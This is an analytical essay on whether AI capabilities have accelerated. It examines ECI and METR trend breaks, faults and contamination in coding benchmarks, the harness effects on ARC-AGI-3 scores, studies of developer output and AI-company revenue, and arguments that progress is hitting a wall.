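| GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 2.6 | 426 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o to o1 | 13.9 | 218 | 23.2 |
| o1 to GPT-5 | 7.3 | 233 | 11.5 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 17.0 | 392 | 15.8 |

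Someone comparing each period with the one before could have reported a tenfold acceleration in December 2024, a halving of the pace in August 2025 and a 38% acceleration in September 2026. If we join the two middle periods, the pace from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is 17.2 points a year, and the pace in the last period is slightly slower than that.

The fast second period could have been a one-off jump. We can test this by keeping the starting point at GPT-4o and moving the end date. The pace is 23.2 points a year if we stop at o1, 17.2 at GPT-5 and 16.6 at GPT-6 Astra. If the frontier had jumped once and then gone back to 2.2 points a year, the last figure would be about 7.6. The pace has therefore stayed faster than in the year after GPT-4.

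But that year may be a poor baseline. The next table shows the sum of squared misses for three descriptions of the records up to Claude Fable 5, with and without GPT-4. The break is at the release of o1-mini in September 2024.

| Description | With GPT-4 (18 records) | Without GPT-4 (17 records) |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 167 | 31 |
| A jump, with the same pace before and after | 133 | 15 |
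| A jump and a change of pace | 19 | 15 |

The result depends on whether GPT-4 is included. If it is, the pace rises sixfold, from 2.3 to 14.2 points a year, and a jump alone fits the records badly. If GPT-4 is left out, the earlier pace is 11.5 points a year, and a one-off jump of about four points, worth about three months of progress, fits almost as well as a jump combined with a change of pace. The jump alone then has the better AIC because it is the simpler description.

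The 11.5 figure is unreliable because it comes from four models released within 16 weeks, but later non-reasoning models support it. Epoch AI's series of ten record-setting non-reasoning models, which runs to February 2025, rises by about 6 points a year with GPT-4 included and by 10.8 without it.

There is no good reason to leave GPT-4 out permanently, and the change looks larger when the comparison starts earlier. In the December 2025 edition, GPT-3.5 scored 118.6 in March 2022 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024, a rise of about 5 points a year. The ECI records therefore support some speed-up in 2024, but its size depends heavily on the starting date.

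The end date of the data matters too. METR dates Anthropic's acceleration to October 2025, a date from outside the public index. If we bend the line through the 13 reasoning records at 7 October 2025, the pace rises from 12.5 to 17.0 points a year. The F statistic is 4.0, below the 5% threshold of 5.0. Adding GPT-6 Astra hardly changes the two slopes but raises F to 6.6, above the new threshold of 4.8. Whether this modest speed-up is significant therefore depends on one model, even before we allow for shared errors.

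### Predicting models the line hasn't seen

A stricter test is to fit each line to the earlier data and see how well it predicts the later data. An overly flexible curve predicts badly because it fits chance variation in the earlier data that doesn't recur.

Suppose someone had made two forecasts on the day GPT-5 came out, 7 August 2025. A straight line through the 11 records since GPT-4 would have predicted a score of 161.4 for the day GPT-6 Astra was released, and a line through the six reasoning records 165.4. GPT-6 Astra scored 167. Over the first six months, however, the two forecasts were almost equally good, with typical errors of 1.8 and 1.4 points. (These calculations use the September 2026 scores, which nobody had in August 2025.)

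In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI ran this kind of test systematically on four measures. Two were the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5, and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. Epoch AI built the other two with a statistical model much like the ECI's, using mathematics benchmarks for one, including FrontierMath and practice papers for a school competition, and WeirdML's machine-learning tasks for the other. It fitted eight curves to each measure.

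| Curve | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|
| One straight line | It never changes |
| Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Each type has its own level and pace |
| A line with at most one bend, if the BIC favours it | It changes once or not at all |
| A line with an added logarithmic term | It rises, but by less each year |
| Quadratic | It rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | It rises at a rate set by the fitted power |
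| Exponential | It rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | It becomes infinite at a finite date |

Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to an early cut-off and measured its errors on later data. It then added one more observation and repeated this. The first cut-off ranged from January 2024 for the time horizon to January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each cut-off, but it also checked their errors on the next data point alone and over three, nine and twelve months.

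It prepared the data in four ways to check whether the result depended on the choice of models. One version used only the records, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave every day a value, one by carrying the last record forward and the other by drawing a straight line from each record to the next. Daily values stop a cluster of releases from counting more than a quiet period of the same length.

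Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Across these three, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. These conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data.

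The study does not establish whether the pace is still growing or, if so, how fast. Epoch AI dropped individual observations, or blocks of daily data, and counted a curve among the best if it fit better than the top-ranked curve in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch AI describes this check as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test. Several of the steepening curves did well on individual measures.

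Fitting separate lines also benefits from hindsight. Nobody could have fitted a line to reasoning models in June 2024, because there weren't any. Analysts divided the models this way after seeing that reasoning models did better, which is a milder form of choosing the break date afterwards. The split also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Around the same time, companies began using more RL and letting models do more computing before they answered, so the study can't show that any one of the three caused the change.

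The three measures overlap, which weakens their agreement as evidence. The mathematics index shares benchmarks with the ECI, and all three consist largely of mathematics and programming. WeirdML's different result is also weak evidence, because it covers only a short period before reasoning models. Epoch AI says it would like to add benchmarks from other fields, but few have run for long enough and cover a wide enough range.

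### Other fits to the time horizon

Outsiders have also tested METR's published results for breaks. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, re-analyses the results on individual tasks for models up to GPT-5.2, from December 2025. METR's method treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard, but the post estimates a separate difficulty for each task. These difficulties vary so widely that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for a model as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

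The post then fits four curves to the models' abilities: a straight line, two that steepen and one that levels off. All four describe METR's newer data almost equally well, but their forecasts differ widely. The curve that levels off almost never reaches tasks that take a person a month, while the other three eventually do. The newer data start at roughly the time of the 2024 change, so it is hard to tell from them whether the pace has risen or fallen since.

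When the post adds METR's older results, a kink appears that a single smooth curve fits poorly. Korenblit, a data-science student who replied to the post, fitted a line that bends in early 2024, where its slope rises more than sevenfold, from 0.41 to 3.14. A change this large can still be poorly supported. A method that divides 100% of the weight between the smooth curve and the bent line, according to how well each predicts, gave the bent line only 64%, which Korenblit calls "a lean, not a clear win".

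The choice of dividing point matters as much for the time horizon as for the ECI. On METR's original tasks, the horizon doubled every 198 days from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and every 171 days from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. With the series divided at GPT-4, the later growth is only about 16% faster. Most of the apparent break comes from the pause after GPT-4, which this division puts in the later period.

The post also calculates Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon in two ways. It is 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length and less than one minute for tasks picked at random, compared with METR's figure of about 15 minutes. Yet in one forecast, switching between the two definitions moves the predicted date of a distant milestone by only about ten months, because the two trend lines have nearly the same slope.

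### When to call a break real

With so few models, no single test can settle whether a trend break is real, so a claimed break should pass several. It should appear on measures that different people built from different tasks, and it should remain when researchers replace the tasks within one measure. The 2024 break holds up well when the tasks are replaced, since METR's doubling time since 2024 is far shorter than the long-run figure on both its original and its newer tasks. The evidence from separate measures is weaker, because the measures that agree overlap and the one whose conditions differ most shows no break.

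A real break should also appear when the data series starts or ends on a different date. Moving the end of the ECI series from 2025 to 2026 leaves the faster pace almost unchanged, but moving its start can shrink the speed-up from sixfold to about 1.2-fold. Anyone reporting a break should give the result for several starting dates and say who chose the break date, when, and from which data.

Predicting results in advance is the hardest of these tests to pass by luck. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models has passed it once, with GPT-6 Astra. How long such a test takes depends on the size of the claimed change. The upper edge of Epoch AI's 90% range is about 5.5 points above the line for a forecast three months ahead, and the gap widens by about 2.6 points a year. If the pace doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, the frontier would leave the range after about five months. If it rose only from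 14 to 17, the frontier could stay inside the range for many years, because it would pull away from the line barely faster than the range widens.

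## Do the gains show up outside the tests?

The gains show up only partly outside the tests so far. Programmers who use AI write far more code than before, but they release only somewhat more software, and total use of new apps has not grown. Test scores may exaggerate what models can do, or useful abilities may take time to turn into finished work.

### Why scores can rise faster than usefulness

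Most benchmarks consist of verifiable tasks, which are also the easiest to use for RL, so these benchmarks measure the kind of work that models practise most. Suppose that 30% of the tasks in a job are verifiable, and that a model succeeds at 40% of both the verifiable tasks and the others. Further training raises its success rate to 80% on the verifiable tasks and 50% on the others. Both improvements are real, but a benchmark of verifiable tasks rises by 40 points, about twice the 19-point rise across the whole job.

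Faults in the tests can also make scores misleading. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model gets a description of a problem and has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI, which had assembled the set, then had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that the o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of those problems. One test required a function named "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description, so a correct solution with any other name would fail.

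That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the set. A model that failed those and solved everything else would score about 84%, so the best models were already close to that limit.

Remembered answers, by contrast, raise scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included a setting that the software's developers had added in a later version. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the entire gain of the previous six months, though some of the solutions may have been good guesses. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the problems, and all three had been trained on at least some of them. Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce the description and solution of one problem when given only its identification number.

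OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But a second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, found that about 30% of these tasks were broken too. AI agents supervised by a researcher counted 200 broken tasks, and human engineers counted 249.

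If all the broken tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored much above 70%, but some of them have tests so weak that an incomplete solution passes. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Artificial Analysis had already dropped it because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

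Broken tasks can't explain the whole rise. Even if models had failed all of them at first and passed all of them at the end, those tasks would account for only about 30 of the 57 points. The other 27 came from sound tasks, although models may have copied or remembered some of those solutions too.

### One model, two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games whose rules and goals players have to work out themselves. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, it scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories instead of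 cutting them off.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter adds 36 points. Even with reasoning effort set to none, the model scored far higher with the Provider Adapter than with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

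OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives only the 99.9% in its launch summary. Many reports then compared that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. That comparison suggests a gain of 92 points, whereas the gain is 55 points when both models use the Standard harness.

The older model would also have scored higher with better memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI preserved the model's reasoning and condensed its history. When a chart compares two models run in different harnesses, the older model could have made some of the newer one's gains if it had used the same harness.

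OpenAI argues that the higher scores are more realistic, because ChatGPT and its Codex programming tool use the same two settings. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but its argument is good if the question is what customers get. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it allows a fair comparison between companies. Either harness can measure the pace of progress if the harness stays the same. ARC Prize also cautions that the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike much of the real world, so even a score of 99.9% is limited evidence of general usefulness.

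### From more code to more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured what programmers produced after they started using AI. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, from 2022 to 2026. They studied autocomplete that suggests code as a person types, agents that a developer supervises, and agents that work alone.

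The economists matched each new user with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. They didn't use developers from the same year because many of them may have been using AI privately. The table shows the estimated output of someone who has adopted all three kinds of tool, as a multiple of output without AI.

| Measure of output | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
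| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The effect on commits grew with each generation of tools, from 40% with autocomplete to 140% with supervised agents and 180% with independent ones, but releases rose by only 30% in total.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to bottlenecks. Code is of little use until someone has checked it, combined it with other code and decided to release it. In their model, if one stage produces *A* times as much as before and people's effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output is multiplied by

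[θ*A*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

Here θ measures how heavily the next stage depends on the earlier one, and ρ depends on how easily extra code can replace human effort. The economists' estimates imply that ρ is −3, which means extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. If θ is 0.5, twice as much code raises the next stage's output by 21%. Ten times as much raises it by 26%, and so does an unlimited amount. Coding ability could therefore start improving much faster with almost no effect on the number of releases.

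A simpler possible explanation is that AI writes wordier code or saves its changes more often, which would inflate the first rows of the table without any bottleneck. The developers also chose when to adopt AI, so matching can't rule out other reasons for a burst of activity, although the economists found no sign that adopters' output was already pulling ahead before then.

The rise in app releases hasn't led to more use of new apps. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps on the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. Since mid-2025, the number has risen sharply on Apple's and Chrome's stores, less on Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. New apps' total use in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, didn't increase on any of the four. A growing share of new apps didn't reach even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people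 may need longer to discover them, and we can't tell which from these data. The data also leave out software that companies build for their own use or sell to other businesses, where much of the benefit could be.

An earlier estimate of the effect on output was smaller still. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written code in 30 million commits by about 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but raised the amount of code people contributed by only 3.6%. The 3.6% is an average over all developers, including those who used AI little, so it doesn't contradict the much larger effects on people who adopted agents.

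### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on the company's records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. For its estimates, the paper compares the output of the 564 developers who were active for at least three months before and after each started using AI, and subtracts the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI did not change.

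Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. He et al. attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI after allowing for changes that affected everyone. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and then kept rising with use. Two other statistical methods gave average effects of only 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

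There is little sign that the developers inflated their number of pull requests, though a public target gave them a reason to. The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, whereas splitting work into smaller pieces would have made it shrink. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code collections created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The weaker result for older code fits METR's first trial, which found that AI slowed developers down on mature projects.

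Much of the burden moved to code reviewers. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The company responded mainly by letting AI do more of the reviewing. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The share of changes that the company had to undo did not rise, which is reassuring, but that measure would miss defects that build up slowly.

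We can't tell from this study whether better models made the difference. He and colleagues looked for a jump in output after the releases of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. As a check, they also looked for one after an invented release in August 2025. They found as large an effect for the invented release as for the real ones, because use of AI was rising steeply throughout the period. The rise in output after Opus 4.5 is therefore not evidence that the model caused it.

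### Research with no answer key

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on work that a computer can't score. They gave the agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when a model that works with tables receives data unlike its training data. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not find the answers online or remember them from training.

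For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and access to powerful chips for experiments. It had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The original authors then scored the two papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

The engineering went well. The agents searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who had predicted how this part would go had expected errors that the agents couldn't resolve. Most of the failures came from poor judgment. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When early tests of an ambitious idea failed, the agents dropped it, even though the tests were too small to be convincing. They ended with more than half of their model budgets unspent.

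AI reviewers had spotted many of the same weaknesses. The agents' own reviewing tool rejected every draft, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. If AI could reliably recognise good research, companies could use its judgments as scores for RL, which would make it easier to train models to do open-ended research. We can't tell from these results whether AI can do this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

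The sample was only two papers, and the markers knew that AI had written them. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness produced similar failures, so the first harness was probably not the main problem. The study shows a gap between engineering and judgment in mid-2026. It has no results from older models, and it appeared a month before GPT-6 Astra came out, so it can't show whether the gap was growing or shrinking.

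### Revenue, adoption and spending

The revenue of the leading AI companies grew faster in early 2026. Much of the speed-up came from Anthropic's growing share of the total, as explained earlier, but Anthropic's own growth rate also rose. Todd estimates that its revenue tripled in the first three months of the year, an annualised rate of 81-fold. At its earlier rate of about tenfold a year, revenue would have grown 1.8-fold in that time. He doubts this can last, partly because there isn't enough computing power to meet the demand. The price of renting chips had typically fallen by about 30% a year, but it had risen by 30% in four months.

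Rising revenue at AI companies shows that customers are paying more, but not that their output is growing in proportion. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code, which is revenue for the AI company, rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold.

Growth in business adoption of AI slowed in the same months to which METR dates the start of Anthropic's acceleration. Ramp, a business payments company, tracks AI purchases by more than 70,000 American firms. The share that paid for AI was 43.8% in September 2025 (*Are we in an AI bubble?*) and 44.8% in October (*AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*), then flat at 45% in November. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* describes this as a pause after a rapid rise earlier in 2025, which had coincided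 with a large improvement in the models.

That is weak evidence against an acceleration, because the measure counts each firm only once. A firm that moves from a few chat subscriptions to hundreds of coding agents doesn't change the total. Ramp has since put more emphasis on spending per employee. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* gives later figures of 41% of firms for Anthropic and 39.5% for OpenAI, but these aren't exactly comparable with the older series because Ramp changed how it attributes purchases to AI companies. Still, Anthropic's share had been only 14.3% in October 2025, when OpenAI's was 35.8%. Much of the change since then was in firms' choice of AI company.

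Spending by the heaviest users rose and then dipped. The top 1% of firms spent a median of $7,400 per employee on AI in July 2026, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. In August, they cut spending per employee by nearly 10% (Fortune, 2026). The cut matters because these firms account for about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, but it is one month's change in a small group.

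Falling prices make the spending figures harder to interpret, because spending can stay flat while use grows fast. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* finds that the average price firms paid for a million tokens fell by 41%, from a peak of $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68. At the lower price, a firm has to use 69% more tokens to spend the same amount.

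Part of the fall in price came from firms choosing cheaper models. Frontier models' share of tokens fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September, although it was still higher than at the start of July. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Khazarian, told Fortune that firms were beginning to treat tokens as a commodity. If a cheaper model is good enough for a task, a better frontier model adds little. But cheap models have improved too, so a firm that switches to one may still be benefiting from progress while paying less.

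### Narrow gains or slow adoption?

One explanation for the gap between scores and output is that the gains are narrow. Models have improved most at work that a computer can check, which excludes much valuable work. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues is good evidence for this view, because slow adoption can't explain its result. The agents didn't have to persuade managers or wait for human approval, and they made poor decisions even though they had time and money left over.

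The other explanation is that firms need time to make use of what models can already do. Faster, Please! argues that a new record for autonomy won't by itself persuade companies to hand over control. He and colleagues compare AI to the computers that businesses bought between the 1970s and the 1990s, which raised productivity only after a delay, while firms reorganised work and trained staff. Their results fit the comparison, since the estimated gain grew from 1.5-fold three months after a developer started using AI to about twofold after nine months.

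These explanations overlap, because a task becomes a bottleneck when AI can't do it well or when people don't yet trust AI to do it. Code review may be an example of both. The company in He's study gave much of its reviewing to AI without an obvious rise in reversed changes, which suggests it had used more human review than it needed. But if hidden defects emerge later, the human reviewers were doing something the models could not.

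Bottlenecks and delay probably explain much of the gap for software, since the gains shrink at stages that still depend on people and grow as developers gain experience. The evidence for narrow gains is stronger for open-ended research, though it comes from very few cases. The following measurements would help separate the two explanations.

| Measurement | If gains are narrow | If adoption is slow |
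|---|---|---|
| Output of teams that keep the same model for a year | Soon levels off | Keeps rising |
| Releases after a firm adds more reviewers | Hardly change | Rise |
| Experts' marks for open-ended research by successive models | Rise much more slowly than benchmark scores | Rise about as fast as benchmark scores |
| Use of AI-built apps a year after launch | Stays low | Catches up |

The first two measurements need random assignment. If firms choose when to switch models, the switch will coincide with other changes, as it did in He's study. A large company could instead give a new model to half its teams, chosen at random, and keep the rest on the old one for several months. It could then give extra reviewers to half of each group, also chosen at random. Comparing the four groups would show how much the better model adds, how much the reviewers add, and whether the model adds more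 when there are enough people to check its work.

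## Is progress hitting a wall?

AI progress did not stop in 2025 or 2026. The best score on the ECI rose about as fast after GPT-5 as before it, and models now solve almost every problem on some benchmarks where they used to fail almost every one. But people who say that AI is "hitting a wall" can mean quite different things:

- Larger pretraining brings smaller gains than it used to. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it.
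- Language models can never become reliable or general, however much companies train them.
- Recent gains came from using more of something that can't keep growing as fast, such as computing power.
- New models disappoint the people who use them.

Any of these could be true while the best models keep improving, so each needs its own test.

### Three benchmarks that stopped being hard

If progress had stopped, scores would have stopped rising even on benchmarks where models were still far from the maximum score. The table shows three such benchmarks, on which the best models did badly in 2025.

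| Benchmark | What it contains | Score in 2025 | Score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | About 5% (July) | 97.6% (September, corrected set) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Puzzles whose rule must be inferred from a few examples | 3% (May) | 95% (OpenAI's own table) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many subjects | 13% (early in the year) | 61% (text questions only) |

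The scores in each row aren't strictly comparable, but the rises are far too large for that to explain them. Epoch AI corrected faulty FrontierMath problems between the two dates, and the July score may have been too low because correct answers were marked wrong where the answer key was wrong. But even if half of the original problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% overall would have meant only 10% on the rest.

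They still don't show that progress sped up. Two dates give only the average pace between them. Scores also rise fastest in the middle of a benchmark's range. Suppose a model's ability grows by the same amount every two months, and the S-shaped curve from the ECI converts it into a score. Over a year, the score might go from 5% to 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. It gains 7 points in the first two months and 23 points in months five and six, so someone watching only this benchmark would think the pace had tripled. In the last two months the gain is back to 7 points, and the same person might report a wall, even though ability grew steadily all year.

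Researchers also build new benchmarks out of problems that current models fail, so scores often rise steeply afterward even when the overall pace is ordinary. All three benchmarks have answers that are easy to check. The gains on them rule out a general halt, but they are weak evidence of whether AI can do open-ended work or be trusted to get routine work right every time.

### Did larger pretraining stop paying?

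Until 2024, developers improved their models largely by pretraining them on more text with more computing power. Late that year, press reports claimed that the next, larger models were improving less than their developers had hoped. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a leading advocate of larger models, told Reuters that "the 2010s were the age of scaling" and that everyone was now looking for the next thing. The essay *Is AI progress slowing down?*, which quotes him, argued that it was too early to say this kind of scaling was over.

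Gary Marcus compares the scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power, to Moore's Law, the long-running trend in computer chips. Both are observed patterns, so nothing guarantees that they will last, and he thinks scaling has already begun to fade (R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*). Marcus also says that his much-mocked essay "Deep learning is hitting a wall" was only about the limits of pure scaling.

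Companies' later actions fit the narrow claim. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest pretraining effort to that point, in February 2025, but GPT-5 was probably a smaller training run. Greenblatt took this as some evidence that OpenAI expected to gain less from more pretraining than from more RL. A year after GPT-4.5, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) guessed in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run, though they were very unsure. A longer copy of the piece adds that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were probably built on the same pretrained model, which OpenAI has not confirmed.

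If so, progress in those years hardly depended on larger pretraining runs. GPT-5 scores about 21 points higher than GPT-4o on the ECI, and OpenAI must have got nearly all of that from later stages of training and from letting the model reason for longer. GPT-4o had scored less than 3 points higher than GPT-4. People who expected AI to stall along with pretraining were wrong, even if pretraining did stall.

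Companies went back to larger models in 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a new pretraining run, codenamed Spud, as the product of about two years of research. He argued that better pretraining makes every later step easier, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes while it learns by trial and error. Claude Mythos Preview, reportedly a larger model than Opus, beat Anthropic's old trend. More pretraining may therefore still improve models, but companies don't publish how much computing power they use, so outsiders can't tell whether a tenfold increase brings less improvement than it once did.

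Many experts still hold the narrow claim. According to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), a panel of 12 that Stanford convenes every five years concluded in November 2026 that scaling was running short of new, high-quality data and that computing power for frontier models cost too much. The panel expects the next advances to come from better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. Steady progress on the ECI would not contradict this forecast, which is about how AI will improve.

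### The GPT-5 disappointment

The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 did more than any other to revive talk of a wall. In *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, Landymore describes marginal benchmark gains over the previous model and fans who found the new one worse to talk to. Marcus told The New Yorker that he didn't hear many companies say 2025's models were much more useful to them than 2024's. interez.sk's *Čaká ju koniec?*, which relays his remark, also cites Michael Rovatsos of the University of Edinburgh, who thought GPT-5 might mark a turning point.

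GPT-5's score on the ECI was almost exactly on Epoch AI's trend line, as expected if progress were steady. It was about 24 points above GPT-4's, a very large gain for one version number. But OpenAI had already delivered more than 16 of those points with o1 in December 2024, and further gains with o3 in April 2025. Anyone who had used those models experienced only the last part of the improvement with GPT-5.

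Landymore writes that in November Google's Gemini 3 restored some faith in the industry, although doubts about OpenAI remained. GPT-5.2 Pro followed in December and was again almost exactly on the trend line. Opinion had swung twice in four months without any clear change in the pace of progress.

Marcus's point about usefulness is harder to dismiss because it concerned customers, not test scores. Frontier AI companies' revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025, which would be surprising if few customers had found the newer models more useful. But some of that revenue came from new customers, and the evidence from software shows that output has grown much less than spending.

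Some forecasters also read too much into that summer. After GPT-5, Greenblatt thought very short timelines had become less likely. He calculated that AI would be about four years away from doing month-long tasks with 80% reliability if the time horizon doubled every 170 days. The Information later reported a doubling time of about 110 days, at which the same number of doublings would take about two years and seven months.

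The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was more careful, telling The Guardian there was "a clear possibility" of a wall, caused by some difficulty that nobody foresees, but calling it a minority scenario. Continued progress doesn't refute his forecast, because he expected progress to continue.

### Can language models become reliable?

Marcus has argued for more than a decade that language models will never be fully reliable, however much data their developers use (Stephan, *„Investoren werden sehr viel Geld verlieren“*). The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks the whole approach is a dead end. He left Meta and started a company, AMI, to build "world models", systems that learn to predict what will happen in the physical world (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

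In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun granted that language models do well at programming and mathematics, which he said involve predictable sequences. But he pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours, while nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere (IT之家's *“AI 教父”杨立昆：下一代 AI 须理解现实世界*).

He also argues that text contains too little information. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or 60 to 90 terabytes at three bytes each, which is close to all the public text on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, so the child has taken in about 115 terabytes by sight (IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*). The arithmetic is roughly right, but much of what a child sees repeats what they saw a moment before, so the two amounts of data aren't equally informative. The argument also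 applies only to models trained on text alone, and developers already train many frontier models on images too.

Neither man gives a date by which his claim should be judged. Models have become more reliable on tasks of a given length, as the growth of the 80% time horizon shows. But in October 2026, OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the company's two- to four-hour research tasks. Marcus is therefore right about present models, but this doesn't mean future ones will fail too. People aren't fully reliable either, so his prediction needs a threshold, such as 99% success on a named set of tasks by a given year.

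His argument about generality is stronger. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus point out that artificial general intelligence (AGI) originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. High scores on fixed tests can't establish that kind of competence. The poor marks that AI agents received for open-ended research in mid-2026 support this view, as does earlier evidence. Witkin notes that no model in METR's original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of its tasks.

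The claim that AI needs other methods has become harder to test because developers now routinely combine language models with tools. If every success with a tool counts in favour of other methods, no result from such a system could count against the claim. Marcus credits much of the recent progress to code interpreters, automatic checking and harnesses, and considers this a vindication of neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and logic. GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores show that harnesses do matter, but it also did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol in the same harness, so better models matter too.

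LeCun's prediction that the next breakthrough won't come from language models is also hard to test, because people can disagree about what counts as a breakthrough and whether a model trained on video is still a language model.

Marcus made a much better forecast in May 2026, when he guessed that Mythos would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of online work. Because he specified a model, a test and a limit, a single result could prove him wrong.

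### Will the resources run out?

The philosopher Toby Ord also thinks that progress will slow. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he argues that reinforcement learning (RL) training needs about 10,000 times as much computing power to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times as much when it answers. Companies could make such increases only because they started from very little RL. With pretraining stalled as well, Ord expects less progress from additional computing power than many people had assumed.

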